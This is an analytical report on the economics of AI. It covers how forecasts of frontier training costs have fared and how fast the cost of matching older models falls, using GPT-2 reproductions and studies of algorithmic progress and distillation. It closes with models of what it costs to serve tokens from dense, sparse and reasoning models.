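How well the forecasts for 2025 scored, however, depends heavily on the month in which they are checked. At the start of that year, the most expensive model in the table had cost $50 million. Cotra's forecast was then more than 20 times too high. Cottier's best guess was about nine times too high, and the actual cost was just below its 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion. Both forecasts looked good six months later, after Grok 4 came out.

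Missing models could also change the scores. The cost table omits GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, Epoch AI's range for its chip-hours implies a training cost of $170 million to $790 million, and much of the training must have happened in 2024. Amodei's "close to a billion" for that year is therefore less implausible than the table suggests. He may also have had a broader cost in mind, since GPT-4's hardware had already cost about $800 million to buy. But no public cost figure comes near his $10 billion.

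The cost of training Grok 4 is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated, partly from vague public statements by xAI, that the company used 246 million H100-hours. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. Depreciating the hardware over the run and adding electricity gives the same figure, but both calculations use the same estimate of chip-hours. To perform the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in those hours, the chips would have had to sustain 57% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At a more typical 35%, the run would have taken about 400 million hours and cost $800 million, unless xAI used faster 8-bit arithmetic. These data therefore can't distinguish a forecast that is off by a factor of two from an accurate one.

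### Has growth slowed since Grok 4?

Poleg's chart shows the record training cost rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4, which is growth of about 2.0 times a year by July 2026, below the trend of 2.4. In the underlying table, however, the record rose by a factor of 12.5, all of it by July 2025, so it grew about 3 times a year until then. The apparent slowdown comes entirely from the following year, when the record did not change.

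Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has the highest compute estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The cost table has no figure for it, but at Grok 4's cost per operation it would have cost about $940 million. If compute had meanwhile become cheaper at Epoch AI's recent rate of 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, the cost would be about $590 million. These rough figures imply that training cost has grown 2.2 to 2.5 times a year since GPT-4, which is consistent with the long-run trend. They don't settle whether the $1 billion forecast was right, because the margin of error on any such estimate is much wider than the gap between these figures and $1 billion.

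Compute gives a clearer sign of a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra came about 14 months after Grok 4 and used 1.9 times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models since 2020, it would have used about seven times as much.

Missing data may explain part of that shortfall. The seven models with the highest compute estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google, so Anthropic's largest models are either smaller or absent from the data. Indirect evidence also suggests rapid change in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text from the company's own code. The error measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger training runs could explain this, but so could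 better methods or data.

Developers may also be spending more of their budgets on experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. Total compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI kept growing fast, so neither company faced the shortage of funds that Cotra had expected. Serving customers competes strongly for chips because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Reinforcement learning counts towards the cost of the final run, but outsiders have trouble estimating how much of it a developer did, so a shift towards it can make costs look flatter than they are.

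A shortage of large data centres is a less likely explanation. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of about 3.3 times a year. If the largest training runs have grown more slowly than that, developers probably chose to use the capacity for something else.

AI companies were finding other ways to improve their models, so they had less to gain from being the first to spend $10 billion on one training run. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI abilities began to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not become much larger. Companies may still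 spend $10 billion on a run if the cheaper improvements run out.

Laboratories could also slow growth deliberately. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based partly on how well their models predict text, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's data, an offer to collaborate, and objections to the measure. The proposal came too late to explain why so few larger runs appeared in the year after Grok 4.

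### What remains of the 2032 and 2040 dates

Neither of the dates Epoch AI forecast in 2023 for a $233 billion training run (1% of US GDP in 2021) has been proved wrong yet. The forecast cost for September 2026 was about $370 million on the trend for all systems and about $830 million on the best guess, in 2020 dollars. GPT-6 Astra's estimated cost, roughly $500 million to $800 million in the same dollars, lies between them. If costs grow from there by a factor of 2.4 a year, a run will cost $233 billion in about 2033. At the best guess's slower rate of 1.6 a year, a run will cost that much in about 2039.

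The two forecasts are hard to tell apart at this stage because one starts low and grows quickly while the other starts high and grows slowly, and they cross in the late 2020s. At the start of 2030, the faster-growing forecast is about $15 billion for a training run and the slower one is about $4 billion, a gap still within the margin of error for a single cost estimate. By mid-2032, they will differ by a factor of about 20.

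## Repeated training to the same level: how fast the cost of a given ability falls

While the largest training runs were becoming more expensive, researchers were matching older results for far less money. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $43 in March 2026. By most estimates, the cost has fallen even faster for larger and newer models, but the estimates vary widely, and some of the saving comes from training models with the help of stronger ones that came first.

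The cost of matching an old model falls with cheaper computation and with better methods, and the two gains multiply:

yearly fall in cost = growth in compute per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's 2023 report estimated that price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.32 a year. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold each year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.32 × 3, or about 4, each year. Matching a model that cost $40 million, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, would then cost about $10 million after one year and $640,000 after three. Most studies use "algorithmic" loosely, for every gain that doesn't come from using more compute, including gains from better training data.

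### GPT-2 for $43

The most direct way to measure the fall in cost is to train models repeatedly to the same target and record the cost each time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has done this for GPT-2, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. His target is GPT-2's result on CORE, a combined score from 22 benchmarks.

In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, Karpathy (2026) reconstructed the original cost from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model. He multiplied 32 of Google's TPU chips by 168 hours and $8 per chip-hour. The later runs all used eight rented H100s.

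| Date | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (OpenAI) | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | about 12 hours | about $290 |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 |
| 9 March 2026 | 1.80 hours | $43 |

The 2024 figure comes from *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (Best of AI, 2024), which summarizes an earlier post by Karpathy. The October 2025 figure comes from *nanochat* (Willison, 2025). The 2026 training times come from the *Leaderboard* of Karpathy's nanochat project, and the costs assume $24 an hour for the eight chips.

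By January 2026, the cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The March record makes that a thousandfold, or a factor of about 2.6 a year. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.2 a year until July 2024 and about 5 a year after that. This comparison is loose because the goal of the 2024 run was to reproduce a model of GPT-2's size, not to reach the CORE score. The recent drop also reflects how much effort people put into tuning. Karpathy adapted most of the improvements behind the January run from an existing public project, so someone could probably have trained a GPT-2 this cheaply somewhat earlier.

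Better data produced the largest single gain in 2026. Switching to a dataset from NVIDIA cut the training time by 27%, after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. Less precise arithmetic saved about 4% and larger batches of text about 5%. The last saving, of 11%, came from changes that an AI system found on its own by experimenting on a smaller model.

Training involves some randomness, so the same version doesn't always reach the target. When Karpathy ran the early March version seven times, the average score beat GPT-2's, but three runs fell short. The costs also leave out evaluation and the experiments behind each record, and they depend on rental prices. According to nanochat, the two-hour run could cost about $15 on a spot instance, which is spare capacity that cloud companies sell at a discount because they can take it back at short notice.

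Hardware probably accounts for a modest part of the 600-fold fall. Compute per dollar, growing 1.32 times a year, rises by a factor of 7 over seven years. That leaves a factor of about 85 for better methods, better data and fuller use of the chips, or about 1.9 times a year, which is slower than the threefold growth in the example above.

### Estimates from many models

GPT-2 is very small by current standards. Karpathy's January run took 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/500,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. Retraining large models just to measure progress would be too expensive, so researchers instead compare models that different developers trained in different years.

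The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year and about a 22,000-fold fall over the whole period. The estimate covers only pretraining.

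Ho has since described a serious weakness in that study, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. But some laboratories have better algorithms and data than others, and if those laboratories also tend to use more or less compute, the model can't separate the effect of their methods from the effect of compute. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that the resulting error could be in either direction, and that the study might have overstated progress by as much as a factor of nine.

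A second obstacle was that few benchmarks last long enough to compare models several years apart, because a test can no longer distinguish between models once most of them score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Two models that took different tests can then be compared through other models that took both tests. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

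They then related each model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability rises with compute, and *b* measures the quality of the methods and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*).

Estimating *k* required models that differed in compute but shared the same methods and data. Three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. Their average *k* was 0.168, while *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

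| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times (7 to 50) |

The estimate depends heavily on *k*, and therefore on just 12 models. If extra compute adds little capability, as the LLaMA 3.1 family suggests, better methods must explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. When they estimated *k* from all models instead, the yearly fall was only 2.7 to 3.5 times, depending on which models they tracked. That approach is biased towards low estimates because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so some of the progress due to methods is attributed to compute.

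Comparisons of individual models suggest a similar pace. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and used about a sixth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 2.9-fold fall each year. This understates the gain because DeepSeek-V3 is the better model.

### The 60-fold estimate

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

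The author took a series of scores on a widely used index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score, the author found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in the training compute needed. The weighted average of the slopes was a 57-fold reduction per year, with weights the author chose by judgement, and the median was 16-fold. Individual slopes ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year, and some of the lines ran through only two or three models.

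These numbers measure catch-up, or how quickly others can match an ability after someone has demonstrated it. Followers can learn from the leader, so catch-up can be faster than progress in methods at the frontier.

One critic objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and on xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with enormous compute. A developer that already had better methods could easily match such a model cheaply. The critic wanted separate estimates for matching these models and for matching efficient ones such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

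The author reran the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The weighted average rate fell from a factor of 57 a year to 44, and the median stayed at 16. Several scores whose series never included either model also gave rates of 16 to 26. The critic accepted that the original objection was wrong, though the drop in the average still seemed large for the removal of two models.

Inefficient starting points distort individual slopes. At one score, the series begins with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute. Ho and colleagues met the same problem with GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Sustained for a year, that rate would cut compute by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million. Such gaps reflect differences between developers at one moment, so the median is a safer guide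 than the average.

The method is also sensitive to errors in the compute estimates. It always picks the model with the least compute, so one estimate that is far too low can set the whole trend. An early version of the analysis gave a rate of about 200 times a year because of a few such errors.

Another objection is that models that are cheaper to train can cost more to use. Many of them reason at length before answering, which raises their scores without much extra training. The author checked the trend with two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and scored higher. But it generated about seven times as many tokens on the index's tests, and the author estimated that running the tests cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Training compute is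 therefore a poor measure of the total cost of an ability, because a higher cost per answer offsets part of the saving in training.

Newer models may also have had more practice on tests like the ones in the index. Allowing for such problems, the author expected catch-up of about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The critic used the same data to predict a fall of about 13 times for the same target, but thought even this would overstate real catch-up. Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI, was 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and he warned that the number could change from day to day. The two sides' forecasts are therefore much closer together than 6 and 60, and both sides agree that the threefold estimate for pretraining is too low for recent catch-up.

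### Gains that depend on scale

All these estimates assume that a new technique saves the same fraction of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption and found that the most important techniques save a far larger fraction in large runs.

They first trained small language models with and without various improvements from the past decade. Most of these improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. Multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for techniques they could not test, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100 times, far less than the 22,000 times in the 2024 study.

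They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. For a fairly weak level of performance, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and for a stronger one it needed 29 times less. Extending the two curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives this breakdown:

| Source of the gain | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 times |
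| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| All other improvements, including an estimate from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The first two gains grow with scale. From 2012 to 2023, the total gain was about 2.1 times a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20 times, less than the 32-fold improvement the researchers attribute to hardware over ten years.

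The largest figure in this breakdown, 352, is also the least certain. Epoch AI pointed out that the researchers trained no LSTM with more than 10^17 FLOP, so they had to extrapolate the curve by about five orders of magnitude. They also acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them. The finding that Transformers gain more at larger scales is more certain than the exact figure.

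Small developers that train small models for narrow tasks have gained much less from a decade of new methods than the frontier laboratories have. Those that want to match a large model from a few years ago can use the methods that work well at that scale, but they still have to pay for a fairly large run. Small developers may also struggle to discover more such methods, because the benefits may hardly show in the experiments they can afford.

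Past rates may not continue either. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers saves compute only once, and nearly every leading model is already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, whose efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A developer that wants to match one of today's models more cheaply next year needs new improvements and can't count on the gains from old ones to keep growing.

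Yet recent models have become much cheaper to match, even though the old and new ones are all Transformers. Better data is a likely reason, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed for the same benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

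The combined gain was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give. This is close to the 1.9 times a year from methods and data that remained after hardware gains in the GPT-2 reproductions, which were about the same size. Two different kinds of retraining therefore suggest that, hardware aside, the cost of matching a small model has fallen by less than a factor of two a year.

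Larger models may benefit less from better data because they have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Patel and Han also note that most of their datasets are different selections from the same scrape of the web, and that there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed stock of text. They did not test text written by other models, which may be the most important kind of new data for developers trying to catch up.

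### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for a training run. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an older Google language model, and took 3% of the compute to train. The same principle applies when a developer buys answers from a rival's chatbot and trains on them.

Whether distillation counts as a real efficiency gain depends on who paid to train the teacher model. Suppose a teacher costs $100 million to train and a student that nearly matches it costs $3 million. If the teacher already exists and its owner trained it for other reasons, the student's developer pays $3 million plus the price of the teacher's answers. If the developer has to train the teacher too, the total is $103 million and distillation saves nothing. If ten students share one teacher, each costs $13 million, including a tenth of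 the teacher's training cost.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate because they wanted to know what a model's own training compute achieves. MIRI's author considers that choice unprincipled for measuring catch-up, since developers will normally use whatever existing models they can. Including the distilled models gave about 5 times a year, compared with 6 without them. This small difference doesn't show that distillation matters little, because developers often don't say whether they used it, and many supposedly independent models probably learned from synthetic data. Even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

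An estimate of what it costs to match an existing model should include the saving from learning from a stronger model. That saving is much less relevant to the cost of reaching a new level of ability, because the first model to reach it has to be trained without a stronger teacher. The saving can also disappear if the teacher's owner cuts off access or detects the copying. Estimates of catch-up from 2023 to 2025 therefore describe a period in which developers could learn from the leaders' models fairly easily.

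### A thousandfold fall in five years

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of ability would fall by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. To do so, the cost would have to fall by a factor of 4.0 each year. The table compares this rate with the others, factoring in hardware price-performance growth of 1.32 times a year except for GPT-2, where the costs already include hardware.

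| Basis | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 2.1 times | 40 times |
| GPT-2 reproductions, 2019 to March 2026 | 2.6 times | 130 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 160 times |
| The 2024 study, 2012 to 2023 | 3.7 times | 700 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 7.9 times | 31,000 times |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 13 times | 400,000 times |
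| MIRI, median | 21 times | 4 million times |

The projection is close to the rate from the 2024 study, but Scharre relied on Epoch AI's research and used almost the same rate of algorithmic progress, a doubling every eight to nine months, so the projection doesn't independently support the study's rate. The cost of training a model to GPT-2's level did fall a thousandfold, but it took seven years.

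The high rates are hard to believe over five years. If the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell 16-fold every year from March 2023, training a model as good as GPT-4 would take about 2 × 10^19 FLOP by March 2028, less than half of what Karpathy used in January 2026 to match GPT-2. Catch-up may well be that fast for the first year or two after a new kind of model appears, while the first version is wasteful and other developers are copying it, and then slow down. The rate of about 8 times a year is less extreme and would still produce a thousandfold fall in a little over three years, but its margin of error includes rates well below Scharre's.

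A thousandfold fall in five years is therefore a reasonable middle estimate for large models but too fast for small ones. A fall that fast also depends on better chips and on methods that spread freely. Scharre considered developers who can't buy newer chips because of American export controls. If their only gains came from algorithmic efficiency doubling every eight to nine months, their costs would fall by a factor of 100 to 180 in five years, and a thousandfold fall would take about seven years. Scharre noted that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold details of their most advanced models, which could slow the fall for everyone else.

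## Models of serving cost: whether running AI gets cheaper as systems grow

As more people use the same model, the cost of each token falls until the chips are fully busy, and then stays level. Larger models cost more per token. Newer models also reason at length before they reply, so an answer can become more expensive even while tokens get cheaper. Researchers disagree about how these effects will combine.

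### What one token costs

To generate a token, chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory and do arithmetic with them. Each active parameter (one that the model uses for that token) takes one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. A chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the slower process sets the pace. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, puts this in a formula:

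chip-seconds per token = the larger of (bytes read ÷ (memory bandwidth × batch size)) and (2 × active parameters ÷ FLOP per second)

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory, and batch size is the number of requests the chips handle together. The chips can read the parameters once for the whole batch, but they must do separate arithmetic for each request.

Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up 405 gigabytes. Erdil assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and that in practice it reads about 2.5 terabytes and performs about 1.4 × 10^15 8-bit operations each second. Reading the model then takes 164 milliseconds of chip time, and the arithmetic for one token takes 0.6 milliseconds. Serving one request at a time would cost about $91 per million tokens, nearly all of it for time spent reading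 memory. Batching 100 requests lowers the cost to $0.91. The cost stops falling at $0.32, when the batch reaches about 280 requests and the arithmetic takes as long as reading the model.

That best batch size is the same for dense models of any size, because reading the weights and doing the arithmetic both increase by the same factor in a larger model. Once a host has enough requests to fill its batches, it sends additional requests to another copy of the model, at the same cost per token.

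### A dense model and a sparse one

As a mixture-of-experts model, DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so its arithmetic costs about $0.03 per million tokens, an eleventh of the cost for Llama 3.1-405B. Its memory costs are less favourable. Different tokens need different parts of the model, so a large batch ends up reading almost all of it. If each token uses a random 1/*s* of the parameters, a batch of *b* requests reads on average this share of the model:

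share read = 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)^*b*

For DeepSeek-V3, *s* is about 18. Ten requests read 43% of the model and a hundred read more than 99%. (Erdil applies the formula only to the part of the model that is divided into experts. Applying it to every parameter, as here, makes little difference in large batches.) These are the resulting costs per million tokens on the same H100s:

| Requests in the batch | Llama 3.1-405B (dense) | DeepSeek-V3 (sparse) |
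|---|---|---|
| 1 | $91 | $8.30 |
| 10 | $9.10 | $6.50 |
| 100 | $0.91 | $1.50 |
| 300 | $0.32 | $0.50 |
| 1,000 | $0.32 | $0.15 |
| 5,000 | $0.32 | $0.03 |

The sparse model is cheaper for a single user and for a very large host. Between about 16 and 470 simultaneous requests, the dense model is cheaper because it has less to read from memory. A host needs around 5,000 simultaneous requests to get the full saving from sparsity, which gives companies with many customers an advantage over small ones.

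The simple formula leaves out the time chips spend exchanging data. Erdil's full model includes it, along with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Under the full model, Llama 3.1-405B costs $1.31 per million tokens on 8 chips with a batch of 58, and DeepSeek-V3 costs $1.10 on 54 chips with a batch of 247. The simple formula gives $1.57 and $0.61 at those batch sizes.

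DeepSeek-V3 needs less arithmetic than the dense model, but it costs almost as much to serve in these estimates because the host uses the savings to generate text faster. It produces 116 tokens a second for each user, compared with 61 for the dense model. Erdil chose the setups by assuming that customers would pay up to 16 times as much for twice the speed, although market data suggested a factor closer to eight. Serving customers who accept slower output could cost less.

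Real systems also gain less from batching than the simple formula predicts. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut costs by a factor of 2.6. If all the costs came from reading the parameters, they would have fallen by a factor of 6.

### Long conversations

Batching can't share every memory read among users. The model stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation, called the KV cache, and reads them all again whenever it generates another token. Each user has a separate cache, so adding users to a batch increases the amount of data the system must read.

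Erdil works this out for Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Its cache uses about 360 kilobytes per token, so after 100,000 tokens the chips must read 36 gigabytes to generate the next token. At $2 an hour per chip, that reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens, however many users the host has. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which cuts this cost by a factor of about six but requires more arithmetic.

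Input tokens are cheaper than output tokens because a model can process a whole prompt at once but has to generate its reply one token at a time. Erdil estimates that in short conversations input should cost about a third as much as output. A model that writes long chains of reasoning therefore generates more of the expensive output tokens, and each new token costs more as the chain grows.

### Larger models

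In Erdil's model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 costs $0.27 per million tokens, about a fifth as much as the 405-billion version, which has nearly six times as many parameters. So the cost per token rises almost in proportion to the size of a dense model. Larger models are also slower, as the achievable speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of parameters.

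If a developer increases model size and training data in equal proportion, 100 times the training compute produces a model 10 times as large, which needs 10 times as much arithmetic per token. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year. At that rate, arithmetic per token would grow by a factor of 2.2 a year. Compute per dollar has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so the cost of a token from the largest model would rise by about half each year.

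Developers have several ways to avoid that rise. Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total size can grow without a matching increase in arithmetic. Storing Llama 3 70B at 8 bits per parameter instead of 16 cuts Erdil's estimate of its serving cost from $0.70 to $0.37 per million tokens, and 4 bits cuts it to $0.23. Speculative decoding can double the speed at the same cost. Newer chips may also improve serving by more than they improve arithmetic speed. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times.

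### Spreading the cost of training

A developer pays for training once, so the average cost of a token falls as people use the model more:

average cost per token = training cost ÷ tokens served + cost of serving one token

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, and Erdil's model gives a serving cost of $4.53 per million tokens.

| Tokens served | Training cost per million tokens | Serving cost per million tokens | Average cost |
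|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | $40.00 | $4.53 | $44.53 |
| 10 trillion | $4.00 | $4.53 | $8.53 |
| 100 trillion | $0.40 | $4.53 | $4.93 |
| 1,000 trillion | $0.04 | $4.53 | $4.57 |

The average cost per token falls by a factor of almost ten, but one more token costs the same $4.53 in every row. Total serving costs exceed the cost of training after about 9 trillion tokens. Sam Altman once reported that OpenAI was generating 100 billion tokens a day. If all of them had come from GPT-4, OpenAI would have reached 9 trillion in three months.

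Serving more tokens lowers the training cost per token only while people keep using the same model. If each year's best model costs 2.4 times as much to train as the previous year's, its developer has to serve 2.4 times as many tokens to keep the training cost per token the same.

### Trading training against running

Developers can choose, within limits, whether to gain an ability by using more compute in training or in use. Processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in use, because training also works backwards through the model to adjust its parameters. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens will therefore have used as much compute serving users as it did in training once it has processed about 30 trillion tokens for them.

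One choice is to train a smaller model on more data. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study worked out which combination of model size and data reaches a given quality with the least training compute, but it ignored the cost of serving. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included that cost in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* and found that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. They trained 47 models to check, and quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter. They also found that formulas fitted only to ordinary amounts of data overestimate the benefit of extra data at such high ratios.

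In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson calculated how far extra training compute can reduce the compute needed to serve a model. Under the Chinchilla formula, a developer can cut the compute needed to serve each token to about a fifth by using about 16 times as much compute for training. This reduction saves compute overall only if serving the original model would have taken at least about 19 times as much compute as training it, though smaller reductions save compute at lower levels of use.

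The opposite choice is to keep training cheap and spend more on each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or by generating many answers and picking the best. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated these exchange rates:

| Kind of task | Extra compute per answer | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
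| Tasks with answers that a computer can check cheaply, such as some coding problems | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

These estimates predate reasoning models, but later data roughly agree. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models trained with about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,300 that the others needed. The difference in inference compute was probably less than 14-fold, since models with less training are usually smaller and use less compute per token.

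The trade-off also implies that a developer shouldn't spend far more on training than on serving, or the reverse. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes a laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for serving. If ten times the training compute cuts serving compute to a tenth, the laboratory can use 10 units for each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. The best balance shifts only modestly if the exchange rate is somewhat better or worse than this. A laboratory that has already used every known way of making its model cheaper to run could still end up spending far more on serving than on training.

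### Train once, run very many copies

Optimists about deployment costs point out that a developer may need tens of thousands of chips to train a model but only a few dozen to run it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects developers to be able to reuse the chips that trained a powerful model to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Erdil's figures make the number of copies plausible. A developer with 100,000 H100s, the top of Epoch AI's range for the cluster that trained GPT-4.5, could run about 460,000 conversations at once with a model like DeepSeek-V3 if each group of 54 chips handled 247 requests. A cluster a few times larger could run millions. But these are short conversations, and an agent with a long history to read would take up much more of a chip's time.

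Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* makes a stronger argument, that AI becomes cheaper to use as the whole system grows. It assumes that twice as much serving compute produces twice as much work, and that each tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed for the same work by a factor of 10^*c*. Output then follows this rule:

output ∝ serving compute × (training compute)^*c*

The earlier research on the trade-off suggests that *c* is around 1. If so, a developer that doubles both kinds of compute gets four times the output, because it can run more copies and each copy is more efficient. Each unit of work then takes half as much compute as before.

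The rule has to fail eventually, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Epoch AI expects the trade-off to span only a few orders of magnitude. The rule also applies only to tasks that the smaller system could already do, given enough compute. The case against cheap deployment depends on the cost of tasks that only the newest model can do, which the rule does not cover.

### Paying for thought on every use

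Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that each use of an AI model at its best was becoming expensive. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the earlier model from which Anthropic had probably developed it. Reinforcement learning had made the model somewhat better at the same length of answer, but most of the improvement came from teaching it to use much longer reasoning, up to 30 times as long on one mathematics test.

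| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (a mathematics competition) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ord estimates that the extra training for early reasoning models added only about 1% to the cost of training, but that using 30 times as many tokens makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. More customers would lower the training cost per customer but not the cost of the extra tokens.

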